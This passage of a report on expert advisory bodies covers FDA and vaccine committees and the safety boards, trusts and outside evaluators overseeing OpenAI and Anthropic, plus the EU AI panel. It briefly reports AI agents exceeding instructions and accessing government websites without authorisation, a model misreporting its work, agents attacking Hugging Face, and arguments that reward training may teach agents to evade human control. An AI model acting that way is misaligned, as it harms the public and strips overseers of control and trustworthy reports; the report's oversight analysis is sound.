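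The FDA put the application to its committee on nervous system drugs on 6 November 2020. The briefing paper was unusual, because the agency and Biogen had written it together. It was largely favourable, although one of the agency's own statisticians disagreed. The committee voted on four questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the positive trial, on its own, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
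| Does a smaller, earlier trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, is it reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on a basis that the committee had not considered. It used a procedure called accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, while the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The surrogate here was the removal of amyloid. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate.

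Three committee members resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation. Knopman had not voted in November because he had worked on one of the trials. Kesselheim later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. He had a personal interest in its subject, but its figures come from public records that anyone can check.

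The agency had reasons to approve the drug. Accelerated approval has a different standard, no committee member had voted "no" on the drug's biological effect, and patients had few other treatments. Two later antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials, but those results came after June 2021, and several earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed. The agency could have called the committee back to discuss the new basis for approval.

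Staff of two House of Representatives committees that investigated the approval process reported in December 2022 that it was "rife with irregularities". They found that the agency had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had not properly recorded all their contacts. It had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review.

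The committee's advice did not stop the approval, but its public doubts probably helped to limit use of the drug. Several large hospitals declined to offer it. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which was meant to justify the approval, before it was complete. It gave business reasons and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

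The case was also unusual. The consultancy 3D Communications found only six FDA approvals after a negative committee vote between 2017 and 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

An official who dislikes a committee's advice can also replace its members. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations have unusual legal force because, once the CDC's director adopts them, most private insurers must cover the vaccines without charge, and several public programmes use the committee's list.

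On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee. Kennedy, a long-standing critic of vaccines, called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", as Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026) report in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*. He said he wanted to restore public trust. Research on drug committees shows that concern about industry money is legitimate. But applicants to this committee already had to submit conflict-of-interest forms, and dismissing everyone did not separate members with serious conflicts from those without.

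Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later and appointed more in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. He also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, on the ground that they were special interests. Judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes these changes in detail.

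The new members soon changed the advice. In 2025 they voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal and in favor of leaving COVID-19 vaccination to individual decision. They also voted, 8–3, to end the general recommendation of a hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. The CDC carried out all three recommendations. When Nixon abolished his science committee in 1973, he lost whatever authority its support could give him. Kennedy kept the vaccine committee, so the new members' votes had the same legal force as their predecessors'.

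Even so, health officials sometimes acted without the committee. Kennedy ordered the CDC to drop some COVID-19 recommendations in May 2025, before he dismissed the old members. In January 2026, without consulting the new members, the CDC reduced the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

### The court rulings

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that they were likely to win on two main points. Congress had written the committee into several laws, so the CDC could not change the childhood schedule without it. The new committee also probably broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balance in expertise as well as points of view.

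Murphy found that at most 6 of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had traditionally taken about two years, with an open call for candidates and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's process had taken less than four months, with little outreach. Murphy relied partly on the committee's written plan for balanced membership. New federal regulations stopped requiring such plans in December 2025, so future challengers may find it harder to show that an agency ignored its own standards.

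The government argued that courts had no power to review the vaccine schedule. Judge Murphy asked whether that would still be true if the secretary recommended an injection that caused measles, and the government's lawyer said yes. Murphy rejected the argument and suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken.

The order applied only until a full decision and did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. It limited how Kennedy could choose replacements but did not limit his power to remove members. Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee, because its lack of balance was enough for his ruling.

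Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, objected that a judge was not qualified to assess experts. His comments appear in *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, a tdefender newsletter from Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy once led. Murphy had partly anticipated this objection by comparing the members' records with the committee's own charter, which calls for expertise in vaccines or immunisation, rather than ruling on who was right about any vaccine.

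The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer, Matthew Zorn, said the order kept the committee from working because a court might block any new appointee too. The appeal judges had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law allowed a judge to block the appointments, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

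The appeal was still pending in November. By then the committee had cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a post on a blog sympathetic to Kennedy. The CDC was seeking nominations for new members.

This gap affects insurance coverage because of the committee's legal role. The FDA approved Moderna's new flu vaccine in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, but private insurers do not have to cover it without a recommendation, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Older recommendations remain in force, and the insurers' trade group has promised its members will keep covering those vaccines until the end of 2027.

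### Drug committees since 2025

The FDA relied less on its drug committees in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven meetings that year, all before the autumn, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The agency went against the committee in three of the seven cases, or 43 per cent, up from 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the agency approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven cases are too few to establish that the rate of disagreement has risen, because three or more disagreements would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time if the rate were still 16 per cent.

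The fall in meetings is better evidence of a change in policy. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending committee meetings on individual drugs. He thought they duplicated the agency's own review and took a lot of work. He later appeared to soften this position, and he resigned in November over an unrelated matter. His complaint about the work is partly fair, since a routine application may gain little from a public meeting. But published staff reviews do not replace outsiders who can question the agency and the company in public.

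Other changes affected who gave advice. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, limited the role of drug company employees on committees to reduce conflicts of interest. That summer the agency held two "expert panels", on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause, which critics called one-sided. A government hiring freeze made it harder to recruit temporary specialists, and an unnamed FDA insider told BioSpace that this had thrown a cancer committee meeting in May into chaos.

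On 30 April 2026, at the first drug committee meeting in nine months, the cancer committee voted 6–3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, and 7–1 for extending Truqap's approval to a form of prostate cancer. McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, quotes Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended. She thought the panel had fixated on whether camizestrant helped patients live longer, which the trial was too small to show. She would have preferred a broader discussion of the trial's design, which a vote on a single drug did not encourage.

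By autumn the FDA was again presenting its committees as essential. On 30 September 2026 it began a national search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies on its committees (FDA, 2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, praised their "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny". The announcement did not commit the agency to holding more meetings.

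## Boards and committees at AI companies

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, under which medical groups could challenge the US health secretary's replacement of a vaccine committee in 2025, does not cover a board that a private company sets up. The company decides whom to appoint, what to show them and when to close the board, unless it has bound itself through a contract or its own corporate rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have bound themselves in part. OpenAI has a committee that can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic has a trust that elects company directors. Neither company has given an independent body an express power to stop a training run.

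### Two external boards, at Google and Axon

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders, whom it had chosen on its own, to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

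Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had a board that lasted much longer. The company set it up in 2018 and a year later followed its advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the members voted 8–4 against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back, its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced on 2 June that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had not reviewed.

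Axon paused the project on 5 June, and nine members, a majority of the board, publicly resigned the next day. Smith already knew that members were leaving when he announced the pause, so their decision to resign probably contributed to it. But the plan had also met wide public criticism, and nobody can tell how much each mattered. Resigning achieved more than the members' votes had, but they could do it only once, and it removed the people most willing to object. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon's cameras.

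### The origin of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's directors still control its business. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Nobody disputed the directors' legal power to dismiss him, but they could not make the decision last because the staff could take most of the company's value elsewhere.

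OpenAI's directors formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after the departure of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's research on controlling future AI systems. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. The first version of the committee included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety practices and then recommended a more independent body.

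OpenAI reorganised the committee that September, and Altman was no longer a member. The Decoder lists its members as Zico Kolter, the new chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board. Managers had to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release.

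Because its members are directors, the committee is more than an advisory board. OpenAI also has an advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI (2025) describes it as a group of employees from across the company who assess risks and safeguards and make recommendations to the leadership. The leadership decides whether to act on the recommendations, and the committee oversees the result.

### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

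In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must take into account. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have opposed the change in court. They agreed not to object after obtaining 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned against the original plan. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the nonprofit in control of the new company.

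Several of the terms concern the committee. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* sets out Delaware's version:

- The committee stays with the nonprofit and does not move to the company.
- It can review safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release.
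- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The third term gives the committee stop authority. This power goes beyond enforcing OpenAI's existing rules, since the committee can object to a model that has passed every test the company set. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (Fortune, 2025). He does not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety.

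The committee's separation from the business is less complete. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. The other directors may sit on both boards, so they may have to review for the charity decisions they approved for the company. The nonprofit also held a stake of about 26 per cent in the company at the time of the restructuring, so halting a release could cost the charity money. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

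The terms are least clear about scaling decisions. The committee may review development, but the Delaware terms expressly allow it to halt only releases. The committee could argue that the "mitigation measures" it may require include a pause in training or limits on internal deployment, and OpenAI could argue that they don't. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations, where the committee's power to halt work is uncertain.

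### A delayed model and a new member

There is no confirmed case of the committee stopping anything. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The most likely occasion came in September 2026. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. A few days later, on 28 September, it held back a finished model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She said the model was more persistent than earlier ones when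 a task became difficult, but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or describe its work to them well enough. Neither account mentions the committee.

This costly decision covered training as well as release. It shows that OpenAI's managers can stop when they want to, but not what would happen if the committee wanted to stop and the managers did not.

Paul Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month. While working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped develop a method of training AI systems on human judgements. He later served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and then worked on AI safety for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He called these figures subjective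 beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

Christiano argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, so capabilities could rise very quickly. He also argued that developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which may teach the agents to evade human control when doing so earns more. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down where necessary.

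David Parnas, who thought missile-defence software could never be trusted, resigned from his panel in 1985 and published his reasons. Christiano instead published his reasons when he joined OpenAI's committee. He wrote that his membership was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, which makes it harder for OpenAI to present it as an endorsement. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee does badly by that standard as long as its decisions stay secret.

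### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect one company director at first and, in stages, a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They picked Jay Kreps, a software executive, for the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. By April 2026, directors chosen by the Trust held a majority of the seats.

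A majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees' power is in one sense greater than that of OpenAI's committee, but it is indirect. Trustees who objected to a particular model would have to persuade the directors, who are not obliged to follow their wishes, or wait to replace them. Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 also showed that employees and investors can defeat a board that is acting within its legal powers. Anthropic also designed the Trust so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent. This protects the company against trustees who behave badly, but it also weakens the trustees in any dispute where most shareholders want to go faster.

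The Trust has a smaller role under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards that more capable models need. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions, and the board of directors consults the Trust before approving changes to the policy. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones take the lead. In exchange, the new version introduced regular public Risk Reports, with outside review of some of them.

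The policy covers training and internal deployment as well as release, because a model can be dangerous before it is released. The Trust's formal role in all three is to be informed and to give its views. It cannot block any of them, and there is no public record of the trustees trying to.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", hitting targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network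 of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so extra time would have achieved little. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study those problems directly. If researchers used it well, an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. This is a sensible answer to the objection that delay only postpones a risk, but it depends on companies moving people and computing power to safety work.

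The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

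Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they are, not halting training. The first step does not oblige a company to wait if the evaluators decline to confirm this.

The other companies replied quickly. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would not limit internal deployment. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

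Governments were much less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". CBS News also quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissing "doomsday narratives". It also quotes David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, who thought the companies should manage the risks themselves.

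Alberto compares the dispute to Oppenheimer's with Truman. The governments' fear of a rival is similar, but the people giving the warning are in a different position. Oppenheimer's committee could only advise the agency that would build the hydrogen bomb, whereas Amodei and Altman run the companies that train the models, and each can slow his own company without permission. But they have no assurance that their competitors will do the same, and they have commercial reasons to keep going. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

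### The terms for outside evaluators

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

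Ten days later Anthropic announced considerably more generous terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what it concerned.

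Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. Only METR has reached the highest level, and other evaluators have less freedom. Those at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at that level. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria for choosing evaluators. An evaluator needs expertise, and should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the independence condition. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations, research and engineering. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is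 harder to reconcile with the condition, because the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

The same article noted in October that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for its own evaluators. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such a pledge lets each company choose who examines it and on what terms.

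### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR had begun a separate study of Anthropic before Amodei's essay appeared. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Their results came out on 5 November.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from interviews and informal polls and is much weaker evidence than the test scores.

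METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a board that reviewed only runs above a compute threshold could have missed it. Much of the acceleration came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. A committee with authority only over releases would have had no decision to make about these models.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers at least know that the conclusions rest on evidence they cannot check. The Pentagon went further with the physicists' report on beam weapons in 1987, returning a version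 with so many deletions that the physicists refused it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration might help other developers go faster too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a real difficulty, but Anthropic would have reason to make the same argument even if only its commercial interests were at stake. Outsiders cannot tell from the published text which consideration decided each removal.

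METR also used its access to contradict Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, they also judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration overall. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy appeared to have been crossed already.

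Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older contract that let Anthropic veto publication. The company did not use the veto, removed nothing and obtained only minor changes. The study with fewer restrictions on publication lost far more text, probably because its authors had seen far more.

METR's figures do not show a slowdown, but they also do not prove that Anthropic broke its promise to slow down, because most of the period they cover came before the essay, and the essay contained no promise to stop training. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised new safety measures and a company report on how well Anthropic was following its policy.

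Later in the autumn, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond voluntary steps and proposed a law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the frontier advanced overall. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but said the company would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. Under the present arrangements, Anthropic itself would decide whether it had reached that point.

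The table compares the three bodies at the points where a developer makes scaling decisions.

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The nonprofit's directors | Existing trustees | Anthropic chose METR, which employs the team |
| Training | Can review practices; no express power to halt a run | No direct power | Can examine and report |
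| Internal deployment | Can review practices; power to halt it unclear | No direct power | Can examine and report |
| Release | Can require safeguards or halt it | No direct power | Can examine and report |
| Strongest remedy | Halting a release | Electing different directors | Publishing, with some information removed |

### The mathematicians who advise OpenAI

A group of mathematicians that formed around OpenAI in September 2026 has safeguards for its independence that Google's council lacked. Its members are unpaid and the group controls its own membership, so OpenAI cannot fill it with sympathetic people, dismiss a critic or threaten anyone's fee.

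The arrangement has drawbacks. Unpaid experts with other jobs can give only limited time, and a group that picks its own members may pick people who already agree with one another. The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb had a similar problem with like-minded members, even though the president appointed it. The mathematicians control their membership, but OpenAI can still choose what to show them and whether to follow their advice. Their example would be most useful to a body like METR's team, which already has access and some freedom to publish but is at Anthropic by invitation.

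### Whether the decision should stay inside the company

Companies have three good reasons to keep safety decisions in internal committees. The first is that judging an unreleased model requires access to its training data, test results and incident records, most of which exist only inside the developer. METR's reports show that outsiders who are given access can learn a lot, little of which had been public.

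Insiders can also act faster. OpenAI paused training within days of disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, while the Office of Technology Assessment needed well over a year to produce even a classified report on missile defence. An external body that had to request documents and hold hearings would be far too slow to deal with an incident in progress. Confidentiality has a safety purpose as well as a commercial one, because a published account of a dangerous capability or a faster training method may help others copy it.

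Critics reply that the outsiders who examine the companies have no power to stop them. Experts told Reuters that developers pick their own evaluators and, without agreed standards or legislation, could dictate how anyone examines their systems. Others, quoted by Tom's Hardware, want governments to regulate instead. They compare the arrangement to accounting, where auditors have often had valued customers among the firms they audit.

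The criticism is slightly too strong in OpenAI's case. Most of the committee's members do not work for the company, they can halt a release, and two state attorneys general have an agreement with OpenAI that they can try to enforce. But the members are still directors of the organisation they oversee, and their clearest power applies only once a model is ready for the public. At Anthropic, the outsiders with the best information cannot stop anything, and the trustees can act only through the directors.

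The companies' three reasons explain why a reviewer should work inside the company, respond quickly and keep some secrets, but not why the company should have the last word. The stronger argument for leaving the decision with the companies is that nobody else yet has both the expertise and the legal authority to make it. Proposals for an outside supervisor are meant to create a body with both.

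## The European Union and United Nations scientific panels on AI

The European Union has gone further than any AI company in connecting outside experts to legal authority. Its scientific panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. If most members suspect that a model is dangerous, the panel can formally warn the office, which then has two weeks to decide how to respond. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but no regulator acts on its findings. The United States relies on advisory bodies that are even less independent of industry or government, and it closed one of them in 2025.

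### The members of the EU panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began two months later.

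Where suitable people apply, the Commission must appoint to the panel between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that governments had pressed the Commission to include these quotas because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a specialist in advanced AI, and he wanted people with experience of testing frontier models from outside the companies.

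The European Commission's list of members partly addresses his worry. Every EU country has at least one member on the panel, but 11 members come from outside the EU, one fewer than the rules allow. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Several members have tested frontier models, including Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research. Most of the others are academics.

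Members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Past employment at a provider is allowed. For example, Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, is on the panel.

These rules protect the panel from AI companies, but it still depends heavily on the Commission, which appoints the members and, on their recommendation, the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's own research service provide the staff, and the panel needs their agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Members are better protected from removal than most US federal advisers. The Commission may dismiss a member only for breaking the conditions on independence or confidentiality, though it may also replace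 one who resigns. But terms last only two years, and the Commission does not have to renew them.

Members are paid only for work that the AI Office has requested, and only if the Commission has appointed them as rapporteur, who leads the task, or as one of two contributors. A member who spends weeks preparing an unrequested warning can claim travel costs but no fee. This makes it hard to accuse the panel of raising alarms for money, but it also means that members are not paid for the work the Commission is least likely to request.

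### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. It works as follows:

1. The panel needs a reason to suspect one of two things, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The first is that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The second is that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Passing the 10^25 compute threshold creates a presumption that it does, and the Commission can also judge a smaller model equivalent.
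2. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. It must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.
3. A majority of all members must vote for it, which means at least 31 of the 60.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can stop the clock by asking for more information. It must tell the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts.
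5. If the office goes ahead, the Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer.
6. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so. It can require access to the model and even to its source code.
7. The Commission can then request measures. It may tell the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

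A reason to suspect a risk is enough for an alert, but the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer who refuses information, access or a requested measure can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the Act run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The dispute may end before any fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the process to competition law, in which a company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

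The first trigger may be hard to use because it requires the panel to point to a concrete, identifiable risk. In 1956 the American reactor safety committee had no evidence that the Fermi reactor would be unsafe, only a list of unanswered questions. An AI panel in that position could not easily meet the requirement. The second trigger avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do, not on whether anyone has found a particular danger. But it leads mainly to a classification that the largest models already have.

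### What the Commission owes the panel

The European Commission's *Recital 163*, an official summary of the Act's purpose, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding text is weaker and does not create a duty to respond. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and the AI Office can close one without acting. The office must decide quickly, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closed an alert.

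Oddly, the panel has a stronger right to an explanation when it makes a smaller request. It can ask the Commission, through a rapporteur and with the support of a third of its members, to demand information from a developer. The AI Office must again decide within two weeks, but if it refuses, it has to give the panel its reasons. The Office also reports regularly to the AI Board on these requests.

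Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents the company sends, for a limited time, and they must first describe how they will keep them secret. An alert based on these documents would need 31 votes, mostly from people who had not seen the evidence. The Commission also appoints the rapporteur. If it declines to appoint one for an inquiry that members began on their own, the regulation gives them no clear way to request documents.

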